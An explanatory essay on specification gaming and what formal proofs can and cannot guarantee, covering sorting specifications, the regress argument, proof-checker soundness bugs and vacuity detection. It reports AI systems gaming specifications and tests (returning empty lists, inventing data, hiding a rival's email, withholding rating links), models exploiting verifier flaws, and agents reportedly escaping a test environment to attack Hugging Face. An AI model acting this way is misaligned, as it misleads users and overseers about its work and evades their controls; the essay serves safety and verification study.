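# Specification gaming and formal proof: what a proof that an AI system does what was asked would have to establish

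## What specification gaming is, and what a formal proof says

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that meets the objective as stated without doing what the developer or user wanted. A coding assistant games its specification when it passes a set of tests by storing the expected answers in the program. A game-playing agent does so when it keeps collecting points and never finishes the game. Formal verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and some researchers want to extend it to AI. A system that games its specification still meets its stated objective, so a proof that rules out gaming would have to establish more than that the objective is met.

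The *intention* is what the developer or user wants the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *specification* is a formal statement of required behaviour. It can be a logical formula, a suite of tests, or a reward function, which is a rule that scores what the system does so that training can increase the score. The intention is often first documented in plain English, and the specification can mistranslate that documentation. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models on writing programs together with proofs, treats the specification as a rendering of the documented intent in a formal language.

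### What goes into a verifier

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) sets out the standard scheme. A verifier takes a model of the system, $S$, a model of its environment, $E$, and a property, $\Phi$. It checks whether $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$ and outputs yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. Some tools back a "yes" with a proof. For a self-driving car, $S$ describes the car and its software, $E$ describes the road and the other traffic, and $\Phi$ might require the car to keep a minimum distance from every other object while it moves.

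$S$ and $E$ together make up the *formal model*, the mathematical description that the proof is about ("model" here does not mean a language model). *Verification* means proving that a formal model satisfies a specification, which here is $\Phi$. A *proof checker* is a program that goes through a finished proof and accepts it only if each step follows by the rules of the logic. Checking a proof is mechanical, though finding one can take ingenuity or a lot of computation. Because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, a developer can accept one from a source she does not trust.

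The verifier receives the intention only through $\Phi$, one of its three inputs, and only as far as the person who wrote $\Phi$ managed to express it.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. She writes down the obvious requirement that, for every input list, each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it.

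A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies the requirement that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, because the output contains no numbers. This is true for every input, so the argument is already a complete proof, and a proof checker will correctly accept it.

Requiring the output to have the right length does not fix the specification. *Another classic mis-specification*, course material from the University of Washington, gives a loop that overwrites an array of $n$ places with the numbers 1 to $n$. The resulting array is in ascending order and has the right length, but the original data are gone.

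Both programs get away with it because nothing in the requirement connects the output to the input. The usual remedy is a second clause: the output must be a rearrangement, or permutation, of the input. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-checked proof, defines a correct sorting algorithm as a function $f$ such that, for every list $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{Permutation}(\ell, f(\ell)) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{sorted}(f(\ell)).$$

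A permutation of a list contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. The quicksort *Case Study* in the tutorial for F*, a programming language with built-in verification, starts from a deliberately weaker clause that doesn't require the counts to match, so a program may keep only one copy of a repeated number.

The second clause, that the output is a permutation of the input, is also harder to prove. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) reports on groups of students who had to verify sorting routines with an automatic tool. Every group whose specifications were consistent could prove that its program returned a sorted list, but a program that always returns an empty list also has this property. Proving the permutation clause gave the groups the most trouble.

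With both clauses, the empty-list program fails on every input except the empty list. For plain numbers, the specification now fixes the output completely, since a list of numbers has only one ascending rearrangement. But it does not limit the time or memory a program may use. A program that tries every possible order until it finds an ascending one satisfies both clauses, even though twenty different numbers have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. Software Foundations estimates the time and memory an insertion takes but does not prove those estimates.

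Side effects are even harder to specify. A program could return the right list and also delete the file the list came from, or send a copy to a stranger. In the textbook's formal model, a sorting program is a mathematical function from lists to lists. That model includes no files or network, so no clause about lists could forbid either action. The developer would have to add files and the network to the model before she could write the requirement.

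A language model has produced the empty-list program in earnest. Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, and asked for a program with a proof that it complied. One task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. Besides ascending order, the specification required of the result $r$ that, for every number $x$,

$$x \in r \iff \bigl(x \in \ell \,\wedge\, x \text{ occurs exactly once in } r\bigr).$$

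The condition about occurring once is in the wrong place. It should be a separate requirement on the members of $r$, but here it helps determine which numbers must be members. If $r$ is empty, the left side is false for every $x$, and so is the right side, because nothing occurs once in an empty list. Two false statements are equivalent, so the formula holds. Any selection of numbers from the input, in ascending order and without repeats, would also pass. The model returned the empty list and proved that it met the specification. The proof is sound and uses none of the commands that make Lean accept a claim without proof.

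### Gaming, from a boat race to reasoning models

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the phenomenon as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The definition does not require the system to have a motive or any understanding. When the specification is a reward, researchers usually call it *reward hacking*, though some use that term only for gaming that occurs during training.

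The classic case of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent that had learned to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the ones that earn reward become more likely. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing quickly. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its loop to their reappearance. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20 percent more than human players.

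Krakovna and colleagues attribute such failures to the task description rather than the learning algorithm. In one of their examples, a simulated robot had to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. A fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Nobody who knows what stacking is would think to mention this, or to mention that a sorting program's output should contain the original numbers. They add that a better algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would miss, so careful specification matters more as systems improve.

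Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings to measure how often these models score well on an evaluation by doing something that their developers or users did not intend.

- In the data-entry setting one of the task files is empty, and the scoring script checks little more than that every task has an answer in the right format. Inventing an answer for the missing task counts as gaming.
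- In the sales setting the model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.
- Two settings use programming problems, easy and hard, in which one of the tests expects a wrong output. A program that passes every test has gamed the specification.
- A customer-service model must give each customer a link for rating it. The measure is how much more often it leaves the link out for an angry customer than for a satisfied one.
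- An email assistant sees a message recommending a rival assistant, and the measure is how much more often it hides that message than a similar one about a different product.
- Two multiple-choice settings offer a high score for a wrong answer or for a misaligned action.

All the frontier models gamed at least some of the time in a majority of the settings. Grok 4 gamed most, and the two Claude models (Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4) gamed least. In all four pairs of open-weight models compared before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, the later model gamed more often, by between 32 and 170 percent in relative terms. The average rise was 43 percent in the non-coding settings and 301 percent in the coding ones. Some of this rise may reflect greater competence, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in data entry to game it. More reasoning effort had a weaker effect.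 All six models tested gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlap for three of them.

When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models not to use the specific exploit available, the rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It dropped to nearly zero in the sales setting but changed much less on the programming problems. In practice, though, a developer would seldom know in advance which exploit to forbid. The frontier models also date from 2025, and a few wrote in their visible reasoning that they might be in a test, so the direction of the training effect is a more reliable finding than the exact rates, which are weak evidence about newer systems.

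In the programming settings, the specification is the test suite. Someone could formally prove that a gamed program passes every test in the suite, and the proof would be correct. But it would also prove that the program is gamed, because the suite includes an incorrect test that no program can pass if it solves the problem properly.

### Bugs and wrongly learned goals

A bug is behaviour that violates the specification. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) uses the same definition but equates the specification with "the intended functionality", which makes the empty-list program buggy. If the specification and the intended functionality are kept separate, the program has no bug under the developer's first requirement. Verification is good at finding bugs. If a sorting program drops the last number of every list, it violates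 the rearrangement clause, and a verifier can return the list 2, 1 as a counterexample. Specification gaming produces no counterexample, because the program satisfies the specified property.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, the training objective is right, but the system learns a different one that led to the same behaviour during training. Suppose OpenAI's researchers had fixed the boat race by rewarding the agent only for finishing, and had trained it on courses where a red buoy always floated beside the finish line. The agent might learn to steer for red buoys. On a new course with the buoy in a side channel, it would go there and earn no reward.

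Neither boat finishes the race, but only the one in the lagoon satisfies its specification. A verifier could find the other boat's failure if its environment model $E$ included the new course. If $E$ contained only the training courses, the proof would succeed, and the boat would still fail later on the new course. Fixing goal misgeneralisation therefore starts with the system's training and a wide enough $E$, whereas fixing gaming starts with the specification $\Phi$.

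### Testing and proof

Developers check most software with tests, running the program on some inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. Tests cover only the cases that somebody listed or generated. There are about $2 \times 10^{96}$ different lists of ten 32-bit numbers, and a program that looks up stored answers for a thousand of them will pass tests on those thousand and may fail on all the rest.

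A proof covers all possible lists at once. Insertion sort, the algorithm in Software Foundations, takes the first number off the list, sorts the rest, and inserts the number where it belongs. The output is always in ascending order because the empty list is in order, and inserting a number at its proper place in an ordered list keeps the list in order. Every list can be built from the empty one by adding one number at a time, so the result holds for lists of every length. A similar argument shows that no step loses or duplicates a number.

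Learned systems can perform much worse in the worst case than on average. Kohli and colleagues describe agents that matched human performance on average at navigating 3D mazes but failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. A deliberate search for bad cases found those mazes, which random sampling almost never did. Even such a search can miss a failure, so no amount of testing can guarantee that a system has none.

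However, the guarantee covers all cases only within the formal model. A test runs the real program on a real machine, so it will expose a sorting program that takes a century even if the formal model doesn't include running time. A test can also capture part of the intention that the formula missed. Bursuc and colleagues withhold unit tests from the language models, because a model that sees them can easily write a program to pass them, and use the tests to check the program afterwards. The file for the sort-and-deduplicate task contained one such test as a comment, in which the program should return 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123 for a list beginning 5, 3, 5, 2. Returning the empty list fails this test, even though the proof held for every list of integers.

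## What a proof that nothing was gamed would have to state and assume

A proof against gaming has to relate what the system does to the intention as well as to the specification. Let a *behaviour* be one complete run of the system, including everything it receives and everything it does. Write $\mathcal{B}$ for the set of behaviours the system can produce, $\Phi$ for the set that satisfies the specification, and $I$ for the set that satisfies the intention. Verification establishes

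$$\mathcal{B} \subseteq \Phi.$$

The system games its specification when it produces a behaviour inside $\Phi$ but outside $I$. To rule that out, a proof would have to establish

$$(\mathcal{B} \cap \Phi) \subseteq I.$$

In words, every behaviour the system can produce that satisfies the specification also satisfies the intention.

Neither statement implies the other. The empty-list program passes verification against the requirement of ascending order but games that requirement. A program that sorts correctly and then drops the last number fails verification against the two-clause definition of sorting, but it games nothing, because it meets the specification only when the input is the empty list, where its output is correct. Proving both statements would establish that $\mathcal{B} \subseteq I$, which is what the developer wanted to know.

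The statement that nothing was gamed concerns one particular system. A specification is *adequate* when it admits only behaviour that the developer would accept ($\Phi \subseteq I$), and no system can game an adequate specification. An inadequate one may still be harmless if the system is limited enough. For example, the two-clause definition of sorting does not mention files, but a program with no access to files can't exploit that gap. So a developer can either tighten the specification or restrict what the system can do. A proof that relies on the restriction no longer applies once the system gains new access, so a successor that can write to the disk needs a new proof even if the specification hasn't changed.

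Some intentions concern more than one run. In the customer-service test of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, for example, one can't tell from a single conversation whether the model withholds the rating link from angry customers more often than from other customers. For such an intention, a "behaviour" has to be the system's whole pattern of responses across conversations, which makes the statement harder to write and to prove.

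### The regress argument

Nobody can prove the statement as it stands, because $I$ is not a formal object. The regress argument turns this difficulty into a general objection:

1. A formal proof works only with statements in a formal language. To prove anything about the intention, someone first has to write a formal text, $\Psi$, that expresses it.
2. $\Psi$ is a formal statement of required behaviour, which makes it a second specification.
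3. The finished proof therefore establishes $(\mathcal{B} \cap \Phi) \subseteq \Psi$, a relation between two texts and a formal model.
4. This rules out gaming only if $\Psi$ admits nothing outside $I$, at least among the behaviours that the system can produce.
5. That claim mentions $I$ again, so a proof of it would need a third text, and the same question would arise about the third.

In the sorting example, let $\Phi$ be the requirement of ascending order and $\Psi$ the two-clause definition. $\Psi$ rules out the program that returns an empty list, but it sets no time limit. A third specification could add one but would still omit any requirement its writer forgot.

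Protecting a specification from tampering does not make it correct. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write programs and proofs against specifications that they cannot edit after a review. Philipp points out that a developer can still freeze a wrong specification. Mathematicians face the same problem. When a proof checker accepts a proof about a famous function, a person still has to read the definitions in the file to check that they describe that function.

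The argument is valid, but it shows only that no chain of proofs ends at the intention. It does not show that $\Psi$ is wrong, or that nobody can tell whether it is right. A person can read a short formula and recognise what she meant, which ends the regress with a judgement. Each new text can also make that judgement easier. The definition of sorting takes a line, while a fast sorting program may take pages, so a developer who proves the program correct can read the definition instead of the program to check that it does what she meant. In a few cases the intention is formal to begin with, as when a logician wants to know whether a certain formula follows from certain axioms.

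### Replies to the regress argument

**A partial statement may suffice.** A developer who mainly fears that a coding assistant will delete her files can write down the single requirement that it never does so, and prove that no behaviour in $\mathcal{B}$ violates it. A requirement that some specified bad event never happens is called a *safety property*. The regress still applies, because someone has to decide whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it, but there is much less text to judge. The proof then rules out all gaming that involves deleting a file, but no other gaming.

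A system can satisfy partial statements of this kind by doing nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, dealt with this problem when they verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. Their main theorem lists the outputs that may appear on the console after a user types certain commands. A machine that prints nothing also satisfies the theorem, so they ran the system in an emulator and typed a command, which showed that it does print. The reply works as long as the developer wants only a partial guarantee and has other evidence that the system is useful.

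**Comparing two independently written formal statements can reveal errors in them.** Suppose two people formalise the same intention separately, and someone then tries to prove the two statements equivalent. If the attempt turns up a behaviour that one statement allows and the other forbids, at least one of them is wrong, and the writers know which behaviour to examine. This comparison needs no formal version of $I$.

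However, it finds only the errors that the two texts do not share, and it is hard to make the texts independent. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) translated 16,459 pairs of a system description and a property from TLA+, a language that engineers use to model databases and other distributed systems, into Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. It used two routes, a conventional translation program and a language-model agent. For a set of 40 test problems, it kept only pairs whose two translations state the same theorem. Such agreement is good evidence against translation errors. But both routes start from the same TLA+ text, so if that text misstates what the engineers wanted, two faithful translations will agree on the misstatement. The paper also reports that some of the properties were false, and that more often their truth depended on assumptions that the TLA+ text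 left out.

People who work separately still tend to make mistakes in the same places. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two formalisations by the same language model, or by models with similar training, are unlikely to be more independent than those programs. Agreement between formalisations therefore raises confidence by an amount that depends on how differently their writers worked, and nobody can determine that amount from the texts.

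**One can prove the claim for a whole set of candidate intentions.** A developer who is unsure what she wants can list several candidates, $I_1, \dots, I_k$, and ask for a proof that

$$(\mathcal{B} \cap \Phi) \subseteq I_1 \cap I_2 \cap \dots \cap I_k.$$

If any one of the candidates is at least as strict as her real intention, the proof rules out gaming, and she doesn't need to know which one it is. She therefore has less to get right than she would with a single text.

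The drawback appears when candidates conflict. One candidate for "sort this list" keeps repeated numbers and another removes them. For the list 3, 1, 3, the first requires 1, 3, 3 and the second requires 1, 3, so no output satisfies both. The two agree on lists without repeats, so a program could sort those and ask the user about the rest, if both candidates allow asking. Adding candidates makes it more likely that they cover the real intention, but it also further restricts what the system may do. The proof must still assume that the candidates cover the real intention, and that assumption refers to $I$. It is a weaker assumption than the original one, which is progress, but no proof can settle it either.

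**A developer can settle for a probabilistic guarantee.** People can judge a sample of runs against what they wanted, without writing a formula. If the system games with probability $\varepsilon$ on each run, then $n$ independent runs are all free of gaming with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$ this is about 5 percent, so a developer who has seen 3,000 clean runs can claim with 95 percent confidence that the system games in fewer than one run in a thousand.

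This reply comes closest to escaping the regress, because the judges use the intention itself. But it gives up the claim about every behaviour, and it requires that the judges recognise gaming and that later runs resemble the sampled ones. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) applies a stricter standard, under which passed tests give no assurance about the next input. That seems too strict for a system whose inputs keep coming from the same source, but it suits a setting where somebody is searching for the exception. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents in an isolated test environment that it had tested and validated. The agents chained together several previously unknown vulnerabilities, left the environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No sample of ordinary runs would have measured the chance of that, because the agents did not choose their actions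 at random.

### Four conditions behind any safety proof

The regress argument is about whether a text matches an intention. Kang and Kim place that question among four conditions on which every proof of safety depends. They write the safety of a program $P$ as

$$\mathrm{Safe}(P) := \forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s),$$

where $\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s)$ holds if $P$, run on input $x$ for $s$ steps, has violated the specification.

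A finite proof can cover all these inputs and steps by using an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose a program must never have more than ten files open. It starts with none open, and every step that opens a file first checks that fewer than ten are open. By induction on the number of steps, the program never exceeds the limit, whatever the input.

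Once such a proof exists and a checker has accepted it, Kang and Kim argue, the deployed system is safe only if four further things are true:

- The proof checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only genuine proofs.
- The theory, which is the set of axioms and rules that the proof uses, is consistent.
- The definitions are adequate, so that "violation" in the formula covers what people meant by a violation.
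- The formal model fits the deployed system.

The proof establishes none of these four conditions. The regress argument applies to the requirement that the definitions be adequate. If a developer estimates a 1 percent chance of failure for each condition, she can claim at least 96 percent confidence that all four hold, but no proof supplies her estimates.

An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that an unsafe program is safe, so the theory $T$ used for the proof must be consistent. If $T$ also includes basic arithmetic, consistency is enough to guarantee that any statement of the form $\mathrm{Safe}(P)$ it proves is true. Suppose $T$ proves $\mathrm{Safe}(P)$ but the statement is false. Then $\mathrm{Viol}(P, x_0, s_0)$ is true for some input $x_0$ and number of steps $s_0$. Running $P$ on $x_0$ for $s_0$ steps confirms this, and basic arithmetic is enough to turn that finite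 computation into a proof in $T$. So $T$ also proves the negation of $\mathrm{Safe}(P)$, which makes it inconsistent.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question, which starts another regress. Kang and Kim consider this tolerable because every proof in $T$ relies on the same statement of consistency, which logicians have studied for a century, while $\mathrm{Safe}(P)$ is new for each program. Whether a specification matches an intention is also usually a new question each time, so in practice that condition is more troublesome than consistency.

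### When the proof checker is wrong

A system rewarded for proofs can game the checker as well as the theorem. If the specification is that the checker accepts the file, a file that exploits a flaw in the checker satisfies it. Philipp cites a research pipeline in which a model learned to pass a verifier by inserting an assumption that is never true, from which any statement can be proved.

A file in Lean, the language of the empty-list proof, can be made to compile in several ways without proving the intended theorem. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, name three that are common in AI-generated proofs: a placeholder for a missing step, an extra axiom, and a weaker theorem under the original name. They warn that training a model with a checker that accepts such files would teach it to game the reward.

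Two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, are designed to catch this. Rute (2025) proposed a checker of this general kind on Lean's discussion forum in May 2025. One party writes a reference statement, an untrusted party supplies a proof, and the tool confirms that the proof is of that statement. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used SafeVerify in an Epoch AI research benchmark of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Each conjecture is written in Lean, and a language model must prove it or its negation. SafeVerify checks the submission with a fresh copy of Lean's proof checker, the *kernel*. It also requires the theorem to be identical to the reference and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. The model works in one isolated container, a second compiles its proof, and a third runs SafeVerify. Adamczewski still has to trust the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation between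 containers.

As a cross-check, Adamczewski ran Comparator on the submissions of Claude Opus 4.8, which SafeVerify had credited with 147 solved conjectures. Comparator did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources, bringing the total to 144. Neither tool can detect a *misformalisation*, a formal statement that does not express what the informal one meant. He thinks it likely that some remain in the set, and that they are easier to resolve than correct statements. If so, they make up a larger share of the solved problems than of the whole set.

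Strict checking is slow. On 1,000 requests, Xin and colleagues found their own tool about 10 times faster than SafeVerify and 99 times faster than Comparator at the median. It is faster partly because it does not recheck everything from scratch, and they accept that some rare adversarial files could get past it. A laboratory that checks thousands of proofs at each training step has a reason to make the same trade-off, but a model could learn during training to exploit what the checker misses.

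All of these tools depend on the kernel, and in 2026 several people found soundness bugs in it, most of them with the help of AI. A soundness bug lets someone prove "False", a statement that can never be true, and from it any other statement. Patrick Hulin found one such bug working with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to release notes of 22 July (Lean, 2026). The bug did not affect Comparator, and a program in a position to exploit it already had simpler ways to make Lean accept an invalid proof.

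The next bug was more serious. Lean's notes of 28 July 2026 describe a missing check on one kind of definition, which an attacker could exploit even when the user ran Comparator. According to a postmortem that skybrian quoted on the forum Tildes (*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*), Ramana Kumar had published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, produced with AI assistance. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the false proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs the week before, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report about nanoda.

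Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more flaws, which he found with the company's internal models. According to Lean's notes of 14 September 2026, two are errors in the kernel's logic and the third is an error in memory management. An OpenAI agent used one of the logical errors to build two different false proofs, and nanoda rejected both. Nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited the other logical error. The memory error did not affect checkers built on other software. Because each flaw needs a deliberately constructed input, the flaws were little threat to a mathematician checking her own work, but they matter to someone checking proofs from a system under optimisation pressure.

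After the July bugs, Lean's developers promised to invest in more independent checkers. A forum exchange between Breitner and Hanson (2026) shows that the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of such checkers, was already running in January. By late November the arena run by Lean listed 36 entries, several of them variants of one another or of the official kernel, and tested them on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. Developers can also try to prove a checker correct. Carneiro is doing this in *Lean4Lean* for a Lean checker written in Lean, and the work has already exposed one soundness bug. But Lean4Lean copied part of its design from the official kernel, including the bug of 28 July.

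So independent checkers help to the extent that their mistakes differ, as do two statements of one intention. A false proof has to defeat all the checkers at once, and Kumar's false proof shows that this can happen. Philipp's results are consistent with this. He paired separately written checkers for most kinds of proof, and the work uncovered soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, which are programs that decide logical formulas automatically. When he planted defects to test his own system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the surrounding rules had six gaps, which he then repaired.

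### When the formal model does not fit

The condition that the formal model fits the deployed system has no counterpart in pure mathematics, whose theorems don't describe deployed systems. Kang and Kim illustrate it with the July escape. The only component of the test environment with internet access, which was limited, was a registry from which agents could download software packages. The tests that validated the environment treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but it could also be made to send its own requests to other servers. Nobody had proved the environment secure, but Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the testers' understanding of it would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

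Engineers who study software requirements have a standard way to write such assumptions down. Zave and Jackson (1997), in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, distinguish a requirement $R$, which describes what should be true in the world, from a specification $S$, which describes what the machine should do where it meets the world. Domain knowledge $K$ connects them by describing how the world behaves anyway. The developer has to show that

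$$S, K \vdash R,$$

meaning that the requirement follows from the specification together with the domain knowledge. They also ask for a proof that $S$ and $K$ are consistent, because contradictory premises would imply any requirement whatever.

Jackson illustrated the scheme with an aircraft that must allow reverse thrust only while it moves along the runway. The software cannot sense this movement directly, but it receives pulses from sensors on the wheels. $S$ requires the software to allow reverse thrust exactly when pulses arrive. $K$ states that pulses arrive exactly when the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft moves along the runway. Together, $S$ and $K$ imply $R$. But on a wet runway, an aircraft can skid on a film of water without its wheels turning. The derivation is still valid and the software still meets $S$, but the pilot can't use reverse thrust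 to brake, because a statement in $K$ is false.

In Kang and Kim's account, the link between symbols and the world lies outside the proof. Zave and Jackson move part of that link inside, as premises that an engineer can read and dispute. A pilot who reads the premise "the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft moves along the runway" can object to it. This does not end the regress, because $R$ is also a formal text that may fail to capture the intention, and every term in $K$ needs an informal explanation of what it refers to. But the reader can see which sentences about the world the result depends on.

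Fetzer (1988) drew a more sweeping conclusion in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a proof can establish the properties of an algorithm with certainty because an algorithm is a logical structure, but that a running program is a physical process whose behavior depends on causes only observation can establish. A proof about a running program is therefore at best conditional on assumptions about the machine, and Fetzer charged advocates of verification with blurring this difference. Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter to the same journal (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) that practitioners already understood these limits and that Fetzer had attacked a parody of their work. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), treated the dispute as part of a general question about applied mathematics, where we can learn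 about the world from a theorem about a model only as far as the model fits.

Fetzer was right that no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will behave, and his critics did not really deny it. His argument does not settle how much depends on the remaining assumptions. An engineer can describe the hardware in more detail and prove more about it. She then assumes less about the program and more about components that many people use and test.

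In the xv6 proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the exact bytes that the machine loads rather than the 6,657 lines of source code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. Their processor model is the official formal description of RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, written in a language called Sail. They added their own models of shared memory, devices and power failures. The theorem covers several processor cores running at once and a loss of power at any moment. AI agents wrote the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines long, under close direction, and the whole project took 102 days.

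In the process they found 11 bugs in xv6, one in the Sail model, which is the official description of the processor, and one in the tool that translates Sail into Lean. Trying to prove software correct exposes some modelling errors more readily than others. If the model wrongly rules out something that correct software does, the proof gets stuck and someone investigates. But if the model leaves out something the hardware can do, the proof becomes easier, and nobody has a reason to look for the omission.

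Kaashoek and Zeldovich list what one must trust to rely on the theorem: the proof checker, the processor model, and their models of memory and devices. The theorem also does not guarantee that programs keep making progress, or that one program cannot observe another's data. The lack of that second guarantee would matter a great deal for a system that might send information where it should not.

Failures in verified software tend to occur in the parts that the proof relies on but does not check. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep data or services consistent across several computers, each with a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network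 and the disk, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. This is good evidence that proof works within the formal model, although three research prototypes are a small sample. The results also suggest testing the boundary between verified and unverified code. A toolkit that the researchers built for this purpose could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

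A model that matches the program when the proof is written can stop matching it later. Strelbytska and colleagues describe this as an ongoing problem with TLA+, where the specification and the program are separate documents in different languages. An engineer can change the program without updating the specification, and the old proof will still check. Verus lets a developer prove that the program itself follows the specification, so the proof fails if a later edit violates the specification. Strelbytska and colleagues leave those proofs for future work.

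## Specifications that are too weak, vacuous or mistranslated

A system may be able to game its specification even if the proof checker is sound and the formal model fits the machine. A specification is *too weak* if it is not adequate, meaning that $\Phi \not\subseteq I$. Suppose a program has to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the output be at least as large as every number in the list. A program that returns the largest number plus 1 would satisfy this specification. To rule that out, the specification must also require that the output be in the list.

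A system satisfies a specification *vacuously* if the specification holds only because its conditions are never met. For example, a system that never lets a request arrive satisfies "every request is eventually granted". Contradictory conditions can never be met, so no shop can break a rule about customers who are both under 18 and over 65.

A misformalisation, or mistranslated statement, can come from a detail of the formal language. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so $3 - 5$ is 0. The statement "if $a - b = 0$, then $a = b$" is therefore true when $a$ and $b$ are declared as integers but false when they are declared as natural numbers. This misformalisation makes the statement too strong. Others make it too weak, like the misplaced condition that let a language model return the empty list, so a specification can be both mistranslated and too weak. Whether a specification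 is vacuous depends on the system as well as the text. The sentence about requests constrains a server that lets its clients in but is vacuous for one that shuts them out.

### Detecting vacuity

Model checking is a form of verification in which a program explores every reachable state of a finite formal model. Engineers usually write its specifications in temporal logic, where $\Box p$ means that $p$ holds at every moment from now on and $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ holds now or at some later moment. With $r$ for "a request arrives" and $g$ for "the server grants it", the requirement about requests is

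$$\Box(r \rightarrow \Diamond g).$$

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so this formula holds in any run without requests. Requests may be missing because of a wiring error in the design, or because the environment model $E$ has no client that ever sends anything. Unlike a failed check, which produces a counterexample to study, a vacuous success gives the engineer no reason to look further.

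Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh (1997), in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*, reported that in hardware verification at IBM, typically 20 percent of formulas passed trivially during the first runs on a new design. They found that a trivial pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model.

An engineer can detect such a pass by replacing part of the formula and checking whether the verdict changes. Replacing $\Diamond g$ with "false" turns the requirement into $\Box(r \rightarrow \mathrm{false})$, which is equivalent to $\Box\neg r$, meaning that no request ever arrives. If the system passes this too, it would have passed the original whether or not it ever granted anything. If it fails, the model checker returns a run in which a request does arrive. The original formula holds in that run, so the server grants the request, and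 the engineer has an example of the property being satisfied by a grant.

*Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) gave a general definition of vacuity. A part $\psi$ of a formula $\varphi$ does not affect $\varphi$ in a given system if replacing $\psi$ with any other formula leaves the verdict unchanged. The system satisfies $\varphi$ vacuously if $\varphi$ holds and some part does not affect it. There are infinitely many possible replacements, but when $\psi$ occurs only once, it is enough to test the one least favorable to $\varphi$. This is "false" if making $\psi$ true more often can only help $\varphi$, as with $\Diamond g$, and "true" if it can only hurt, as with $r$ on the left of the arrow. If $\varphi$ still holds after that replacement, it holds after any other, so the whole test takes about one extra run of the model checker for each part of the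 formula.

A vacuous pass does not always indicate a mistake. Replacing $r$ with "true" gives $\Box\Diamond g$, which requires that grants keep coming whether or not anyone asks. A server that offers access to each client in rotation satisfies this, so the test flags it, although rotation may be what the engineer wanted.

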